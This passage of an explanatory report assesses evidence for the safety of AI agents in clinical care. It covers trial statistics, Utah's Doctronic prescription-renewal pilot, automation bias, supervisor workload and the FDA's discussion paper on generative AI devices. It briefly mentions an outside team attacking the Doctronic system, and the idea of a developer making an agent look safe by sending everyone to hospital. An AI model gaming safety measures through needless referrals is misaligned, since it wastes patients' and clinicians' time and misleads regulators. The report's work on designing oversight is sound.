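If one failure occurs in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, gives the general formula for a record with no failures, n = −ln(α)/p, where α is the accepted chance that a system with failure rate p would pass. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of failure-free cases needed to show the same 1 in 1,000 rate from 3,000 to 4,600.

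In continuous care, it makes more sense to count hours. Showing that an agent causes less than one serious harm per million hours takes about three million hours of care without any such harm, or some 340 patient-years. An agent caring for 2,000 patients would reach that total in about two months. The target is less strict than it sounds, because at one serious harm per million hours, those 2,000 patients would suffer 17 or 18 serious harms a year.

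### Using earlier evidence

These calculations leave out everything engineers learned before the trial. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious way to include that knowledge. Assessors state how confident they already are that the system meets a certain goal, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

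Suppose bench tests of the morphine pump's dose limit make engineers 80% confident that it allows an overdose on at most one night in 10,000. They would then need about 1,730 nights without an overdose to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula. If they were only 50% confident at the start, they would need about 3,270 nights, which is more than the simple rule requires, so weak earlier evidence wouldn't shorten the trial.

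Zhao and colleagues suggest that this early confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. The pump's dose limit fits that description, unlike the agent's judgement of pain. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for using all available information, because deliberately pessimistic figures can distort later decisions. But a manufacturer has a reason to overstate its early confidence, so somebody independent should set that figure.

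### Why the sums are too optimistic

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that hospitals' own systems had missed about half the harm that reviewers identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Detection may be even worse at home. If a trial detects only half of all harms, the upper limit on the harm rate after 250 cases with no detected harm doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%.

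The trial patients may also differ from those who use the system later. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined 34 registered trials of AI devices authorised in the United States. They found that 42% of the heart device trials excluded pregnant women, and that trials in several specialties excluded people with mental impairment or those who didn't speak English. Three thousand nights without a problem among patients who can rate their own pain would be little evidence that a system is safe for patients who are confused.

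Updates are another problem. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a self-driving car's record of few accidents stops being valid evidence as soon as its code changes. By that standard, an agent with monthly updates would need about 4,200 patients to collect three million hours within 30 days, and the count would start again after each update. Participants at a November 2025 workshop held by PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, discussed a looser approach. A company would validate a principle, such as safe dose adjustment, and would then only have to show that later versions conform to it. This could work for fixed dosing rules, but a new language model might pass different facts to the same rules.

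The most serious problem for software is a fault that affects every patient at once. Testing for such a fault in 10,000 homes provides no more evidence than testing in one. A trial with 10,000 patients could collect three million hours in 12 and a half days, but if it ran in June, it would miss the spring night when the clocks go forward. A pump that used the displayed time to enforce an hour's gap between doses could that night give a second dose within minutes of the first, in thousands of homes.

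### The ladder of evidence

Developers can collect evidence in stages, most of which expose patients to more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the system handles a fixed set of cases correctly | Whether patients would fare better |
| Simulation | How it responds to rare emergencies, repeated thousands of times | Problems the simulation leaves out |
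| Shadow mode | How it performs on a hospital's own patients and data | What would follow if staff or machines acted on its output |
| Supervised use | How staff and the system perform together | How the system would perform alone |
| Randomised trial | Whether it changes patients' outcomes | Rare harms, or the effects of later versions |
| Wide use | Rare harms and unusual patients | The cause of a harm, unless someone compares similar patients |

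Benchmarks are most useful for finding faults to fix. *ClinicalMC* (2026) tests models over several rounds of a patient's care and analyses 200 of their errors. In some, the model missed a small but important change, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result. An agent that watches patients overnight would need to catch these changes, but the benchmark can't show how often an agent would miss them on a ward.

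In shadow mode, a system has to handle a hospital's real mix of patients and imperfect data. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that hid the software's output from clinicians and used the results to prepare a DCB0160 safety case. Practice varies widely, and a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for such trials.

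Shadow mode is less informative for an agent that treats patients than for software that reads X-rays. In the diuretic example, suppose the agent would have doubled the dose on Thursday, but the nurse left it unchanged. The man's weight on Saturday then reflects the nurse's decision. Researchers can compare the two decisions, but they can't see how the agent would have handled the effects of doubling the dose.

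Supervised use and a randomised trial can give different impressions of the same kind of tool. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' entries and warn them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied 39,849 visits there and found that the tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but not significantly. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial didn't show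 that their patients recovered more often.

The trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, as the paper's discussion acknowledges, although its summary describes the tool as "safe". Only 31 of the analysed patients died or went into hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. Experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 42 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians could ignore that advice, so the trial can't show what would happen if an agent acted on it.

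Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Their search relied on links in FDA documents and on automated searches, so it probably missed some trials, but not nearly enough to account for the other 1,323 devices.

Wide use can reveal harms that small trials miss. *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* cites a study of just over a million gallbladder removals in the United States, in which bile-duct injuries that needed reconstruction followed 0.7% of robot-assisted operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole ones. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found a similar threefold difference among low-, medium- and high-risk patients, so the difference is unlikely to have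 arisen because robots were used on sicker patients. Surgeons controlled these robots, and inexperience with the robots might explain part of the difference.

A staged release can limit the number of people exposed while this evidence builds up. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that test flights can't show that an aircraft type will never fail in decades of service, but they can justify six months with a small fleet, whose record then helps to justify a larger one. For an agent, after six months with 50 patients and no serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as one per 73,000 hours of care. Six more months with 200 patients, again without serious harm, would lower that limit to one per 365,000 hours. The earliest patients face the most uncertainty, so they need the closest supervision.

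### Trials that test whether a system is no worse

An agent might be worth using even if it is no safer than a nurse, because it could reach more people. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The new treatment passes if the whole uncertainty range for the difference stays within the margin.

In the Kenyan trial, the estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. With a margin of five extra failures per 1,000, the tool would have passed. But the researchers had not set a margin in advance. Choosing one after seeing the results would prove little, because anyone could pick a margin that gave the answer they wanted.

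Researchers choose the margin partly from earlier trials of the current treatment. If that treatment prevents 40 hospital admissions per 1,000 patients, a margin of 40 would allow a useless system to pass. A margin of 20 would preserve at least half the benefit. Researchers must also judge whether patients would accept that much extra risk in return for something else, such as care at night. If each new system is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, care can deteriorate over several generations, so later trials should refer back to the original standard. Trials also need to be run carefully, because patients who receive the wrong treatment make the two groups look more alike, which favours the new system.

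Bile-duct injury shows how large such a trial might have to be. The usual rate depends on the patients and the definition. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives 0.1% for major injuries in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies, while studies listed in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* range from 0.09% to 3.28%. The calculation below uses 0.23%, the rate for keyhole surgery in the American study of patient complexity. If an autonomous robot were exactly as safe as surgeons, a trial with a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority would need approximately this many patients per group:

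n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Here p is the usual injury rate and M is the margin. The factor 10.5 also ensures that a robot that is worse by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

| Margin, in percentage points | Injury rate at the margin | Patients in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33% | About 96,000 |
| 0.23 | 0.46% | About 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | About 3,900 |

The smallest trial would be the easiest to run, but a robot that tripled the injury rate would still fall within its margin. Injury rates for robot-assisted and ordinary keyhole surgery differed by about that much in the American study.

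Trials of common harms can be much smaller. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in October 2018. With a margin of five percentage points, the same formula gives a trial size of about 3,200 patients, though a trial that randomised whole wards would need more. Hospitals could therefore find out fairly quickly whether an agent changes the overall rate of harm, but not whether it causes a fatal overdose once in 10,000 patients.

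### Which care to compare it with

The result also depends on which clinicians the agent is compared with. An agent that matches the average clinician could still be worse for patients whose current clinician is better than average. Requiring it to match the best clinicians would protect those patients, but most people never see the best clinicians and might wait years for a system that could already help them.

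Participants in the PHTI workshop felt strongly that a system should be compared with the care patients get today, which may be none, rather than with ideal care. They noted that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. The workshop included developers and investors, who benefit from an easier comparison, as well as clinicians, health plans and officials. PHTI's list of participants doesn't mention patients.

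Current care can also be a poor standard, as the blocked pump case on a hospital ward showed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that 43% of the harms found among Medicare patients were preventable. Comparing an agent with current care is a reasonable test of whether it would make patients worse off, but a hospital choosing between an agent and another nurse should compare the agent with what that nurse could achieve.

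### More uncertainty where care is scarce

Suppose a trial shows that heart failure patients cared for by an agent suffer between 20 and 50 serious harms a year per 1,000 patients, compared with 25 for patients with a specialist nurse and 60 for patients with no specialist care. Even at 50, the agent would be safer than no specialist care, but patients who would otherwise have a nurse could suffer twice as many harms. A health system could reasonably offer the agent now to patients without a nurse and wait for a larger trial before replacing any nurses. Waiting for certainty about both groups would leave patients without a nurse untreated in the meantime.

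Abulibdeh and colleagues object to sending poorly tested tools to poorer countries without local validation or safeguards. Two-thirds of the trials they found took place only in the United States, so a range like 20 to 50 might not hold elsewhere. Places with few clinicians also have fewer people to answer an agent's calls or notice the harm it causes. Once a cheap agent is in place, a government may stop trying to recruit nurses, and a temporary exception would then become permanent.

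Good trials are still possible where doctors and nurses are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, yet Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in Kenya in less than three months. A health system that adopts an agent because it has no nurses could introduce the agent to clinics in random order and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting. Patients would get the agent sooner than if everyone waited for a separate trial, and the health system could stop the rollout if the first clinics did worse.

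## Human supervision and its limits

Most plans for AI agents in patient care rely on a person to catch the mistakes that testing missed. How many they catch in time depends partly on when they see the agent's work, because some mistakes that are easy to correct before an action takes effect cannot be reversed afterwards.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Mode | What the supervisor sees | How long they have | What they can still undo |
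|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed action and the facts the agent supplies | As long as the patient can safely wait | The whole action, because it hasn't happened yet |
| Watching and intervening | Live readings or video | Seconds to minutes | Only the part that hasn't happened yet |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | The full record of a few cases | Days or weeks | Usually little for that patient, but they can change the agent for later ones |
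| Being available on call | Only the cases the agent passes on | Whatever is left after the call and the journey | Whatever the delay has not made permanent |

Requiring human approval gives the most control, but a nurse who approves a morphine dose by phone sees the patient's pain score and breathing rate without seeing her face. Approval also can't catch an action the agent should have proposed but didn't, and neither can the rule layers in the heart-failure agents.

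A person supervising an agent can notice an omission, but must do so in time to correct it. A surgeon taking over from a robot may have only a second or two.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's decisions finds common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, two of them harmful, and a doctor reviews a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the harmful decisions is 19% (1 − 0.9²). After four months the chance is 57%, and by then the agent has made eight harmful decisions. The doctor could find harmful decisions sooner by reviewing riskier cases instead of a random sample.

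A clinician on call depends on the agent to recognise when it needs help. If the agent mistakes a patient's overdose for sleep, it won't call, and the clinician has no way of knowing that something is wrong. When the agent does call, the clinician hasn't been following the case and may need several minutes to understand it.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

One of the best-documented attempts to reduce supervision in stages is a pilot in Utah, where software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a much smaller job than continuous care. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated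 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure for renewing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

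The AI system must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal carries a label showing that it came from an AI system.

The list has about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for blood pressure, asthma and depression. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled drugs such as opioids. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes furosemide, the diuretic from the heart-failure example, which can lower potassium. The list originally included flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms that can also cause dangerous ones.

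The agreement has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

News reports have described these phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would require at least 2,250 reviews. Under the signed agreement, 250 patients who renewed one drug each would provide an average of no more than 28 cases per class. Even if all 28 cases in a class went well, the true failure rate in that class could still be about 10%, and a perfect record with blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence of how the system would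 perform with blood thinners.

The agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no level that the software must reach before the next phase. One measure is the share of requests that the software approves, which by itself does not show whether the software is safe.

### The first five months of results

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains why people quote two different agreement rates. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The rough breakdown per 1,000 requests is as follows.

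| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is a better estimate of how often a single doctor would have approved the renewal. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 655 approved renewals, they might have questioned some of them.

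The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent fall, the doctor may not have known about it either. High agreement could also mean the doctors deferred to the software. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

The 87 cautious cases took up doctors' time, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce the workload, but it might let through renewals that the present version would have stopped. The results so far would then be from an earlier version.

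After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

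### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on clinical grounds that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. Without that assessment, they warned, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

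The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it invited the board to review the data. The reply answered the concern about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. The January announcement had promoted the system as "autonomous AI".

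The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board unanimously ratified its letter in May and asked for a joint meeting. The minutes also record its two public members explaining why they had not signed the letter. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

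The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the clinical argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not reliably their recent blood tests or a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment. It did not recommend requiring either, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of the people the pilot could help most.

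The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. These narrower operating limits came after doctors and pharmacists had criticised a list that the state's experts had already checked.

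### Where the pilot stands now

A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. After nine months, either fewer than 250 patients had completed the process or the state wanted more evidence before moving on. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it could be extended once, for up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs.

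Utah has approved more pilots. Nolla Health's software can prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who have not had them before. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, which will be reviewed before release at first and only after release in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two large health systems and plans to use outside evaluators.

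### Experiments on automation bias

The first phase in Utah protects patients only if the doctors notice bad recommendations, and experiments suggest that clinicians often don't. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

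In a larger experiment published the same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. An agent that explains each order may therefore still mislead the nurse who approves it.

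Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who already had at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice from a language model that contained planted errors in three of six cases, and the rest received advice without planted errors. The doctors who were given the errors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

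All three experiments used written cases or stored images, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, and some clinicians might have become suspicious of it after working with it for a month. But rarer errors can be harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search pictures of packed bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A nurse who has approved 300 correct orders in a row may be similarly prone to miss an error in the next one.

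Wu and colleagues found that clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. A supervisor has to know when to disagree, and telling staff to be more sceptical could replace one kind of error with the other.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor needs the skill that the agent is taking over in order to know when to disagree with it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that people may lose some of that skill within months. It covered 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

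The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something other than AI use may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which supports his doubt. A change in workload or patients would explain this more easily than lost skill alone, although both may have contributed.

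A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning some clinicians to regular days without the software and then testing everyone without it. Such a trial would be especially useful in nursing. A nurse who has spent a year only watching an agent adjust opioids may be slow to choose a dose when the agent fails, and a newly qualified nurse may never have learned how to choose one.

### How many patients one person can supervise

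Suppose an agent can leave each patient for 18 minutes on average before a supervisor has to spend two minutes on them. Researchers who study how many robots one person can control use a simple formula:

number of patients = 18 / 2 + 1 = 10

While the supervisor helps one patient, the other nine wait, and each patient's turn comes round after exactly 18 minutes. The supervisor would be busy every minute of the shift, with no time to write notes or use the toilet. The formula also assumes that patients need help one at a time.

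In practice, they don't. Each patient needs the supervisor 10% of the time, and if these needs arise independently, the chance that two or more of the ten need help at a given moment is:

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 26%

Even this is optimistic, because it ignores patients who are still waiting for help when the next one calls. If the gaps and visits vary randomly in length around their averages and the supervisor can help only one patient at a time, two or more patients need help at the same time about 65% of the time, and the average wait is four minutes. With four patients instead of ten, the figures fall to about 11% and 43 seconds. Four minutes may be harmless for a question about potassium but far too long for someone who has stopped breathing.

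Patients also tend to need the supervisor at the same time, particularly at night. If an internet failure makes ten agents hand over to one supervisor at once, and each handover takes two minutes, the last patient waits 18 minutes. If each handover takes five minutes because the supervisor needs longer to understand the case, the last patient waits 45 minutes. A hospital therefore has to staff for the worst hour it can reasonably expect, or give each agent a fallback that keeps the patient safe until the supervisor is free.

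In home care, most of the time goes on travel. If a hospice nurse covers 40 homes overnight and each home needs a visit on one night in 20, the nurse makes two visits on an average night. At 90 minutes each, including the drive, those visits take three hours of an eight-hour shift, so about three calls in eight will come while the nurse is busy with another patient. A remote supervisor could answer some of these calls sooner, but couldn't give an antidote or turn someone in bed.

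Giving each supervisor fewer patients reduces the waiting but can make the night monotonous. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. A nurse watching four stable patients on a screen at 4 a.m. has much the same task, and would probably do it better with other work to do at the bedside and an alarm that sounds when something changes.

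### When approval makes care worse

Some researchers and developers argue that routine human approval can harm patients. The clearest case is a fast closed loop, such as an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes. It would need approval 96 times in an eight-hour night. Nobody could do this well, and the wearer would get no sleep. Approval also causes delays in slower care. If a nurse had to approve each extra dose for the woman with pancreatic cancer, she would be in pain until the nurse answered.

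A person can also make a good decision worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with medicine, and a hospital often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better. But the result is a good reason to test whether human approval makes an agent safer instead of assuming that it does.

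Utah's officials say in their memorandum that doctors covering for colleagues often approve prescription renewals from a queue, with little review of recent tests, although they acknowledge that precise national data are limited. If so, requiring a doctor's approval may add less protection than the licensing board assumes. Delay can also cause harm, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. The officials cite an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But many of those patients had other reasons, such as cost or side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths, and the pilot has not yet produced evidence that it prevents any.

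The argument is strongest for small, frequent actions that are easy to correct, within limits the agent can't exceed. It is much weaker for a tenfold dose increase or a cut through a duct, where a minute's delay usually does little harm and a mistake may be permanent. A hospital could require approval for those actions and let the agent take the small ones alone, with a review afterwards.

### What would make supervision real

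The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. The ten also include interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent, and legibility, which means that they can understand what it is doing. A hospital ward would have to put these into practice in ways that an inspector could check.

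The supervisor needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager, and a stop control that works even if the agent has failed. Stopping the agent must also trigger a fallback that keeps the patient safe. Only a minority of nurses in the Black Book poll felt safe overriding AI. A hospital could count how often staff override the agent and check that no one is penalized for it.

A nurse who has ten seconds to review each of an AI agent's orders can check that the dose is within the limit but can't read the patient's record. If a proper check takes a minute and the agent produces 100 orders a night, the hospital has to set aside an hour and 40 minutes of the nurse's shift for the approvals to be more than a formality.

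The York researchers' requirements for an infusion pump already included training in its limitations and continued practice of clinical skills. A nurse who has seen the morphine agent mistake a full bladder for pain is more likely to ask about the bladder. Aviation offers a model for continued practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, concerned about heavy use of autopilots, advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. A ward could do the same by having nurses adjust doses themselves on one shift in ten. This would also show whether the ward could cope if the agent failed.

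None of this shows whether a supervisor is catching errors. A hospital could measure that by planting errors, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. For example, the hospital could add two false orders to the 100 that a nurse approves each night, with a lock that prevents them from reaching a patient. If the nurse caught 32 of the 40 false orders planted over 20 nights, the detection rate would be 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 64% to 91%.

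Planted errors take up staff time, and staff may feel that the hospital is trying to trap them or learn to recognise the fakes. The hospital can reduce these problems by telling staff about the programme, copying errors that the agent has made, and using the results to change workloads rather than to punish people. The tests would also have helped in Utah, because the 91% agreement would have meant very little if Doctronic's doctors had approved most of a set of planted bad renewals.

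A hospital can use a measured detection rate directly in its safety case. If nurses catch 80% of planted errors, the hospital should treat their approval as a barrier that fails at least one time in five. The hospital would also have to repeat the test at night, when the same nurse may catch fewer errors.

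## Authorisation before use and monitoring afterwards

A medical device regulator usually decides whether a company may sell an agent. The hospital then decides whether to use it on its own wards, and a clinician decides whether it suits a particular patient. Regulators designed their procedures mainly for products that do one job and rarely change, but an agent built on a language model may do many jobs and change every month.

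### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on devices that use language models and other AI that generates content. The paper is neither law nor guidance. The FDA left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes, and a legal commentary on Mondaq, *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, concludes that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Until then, existing device rules apply.

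The FDA's proposed grid grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. At the lowest level of independence, software only gives information, such as a score for a person's risk of heart disease. The next levels are software that recommends an action, software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and software that acts by itself. The examples below come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by Innolitics, a firm that sells help with FDA applications.

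| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an action | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation wouldn't lower its grade. The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as errors, so a developer couldn't make an agent look safe by having it send everyone to hospital. The morphine agent would be in the highest-risk corner of the grid.

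The grid suits single decisions better than continuous care. One slightly high diuretic dose may do little harm, but the same mistake every day for a month can damage the kidneys. The FDA plans to assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into directing treatment. It could assess a whole night or month of care in the same way.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes in American device law.

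### Testing software somewhat like a clinician

Nobody can test every sentence that a patient might say to an agent. The FDA is therefore considering an approach that borrows from medical training, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Examiners test doctors on a range of abilities rather than on every case they will meet, and supervisors then watch the doctors at work.

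The software equivalent of the exam would be a set of benchmarks covering ten areas. These include recognising emergencies, refusing tasks outside the product's scope, indicating uncertainty, adjusting doses for patients with poor kidney function, and giving the same answer when a question is rephrased. An agent would also have to detect when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. The tests would apply to the finished product, including its instructions and tools, not just the language model.

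The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the device on old patient records, run it in shadow mode (where its output doesn't affect care), have it converse with trained actors, ask clinicians to review real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device. Another language model could grade the answers, but only if it was independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model under test.

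Many device makers license a language model that they can't inspect. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file describing the training data, known failures in health care and their commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

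The FDA notes that some agents may not count as medical devices, and it asks whether those that do need extra tests and oversight. It proposes no separate rules for agents. On a ward, for example, one agent might both order potassium and draft the handover note. The drafting might fall outside the FDA's oversight, even though the night nurse will rely on the note.

### Responses and other federal plans

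Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the longer responses, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two-part grid but asks for objective criteria for placing a device on it. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them. This is a real risk. If human approval greatly reduced the evidence required, a company could add an approval button that no nurse has time to use properly.

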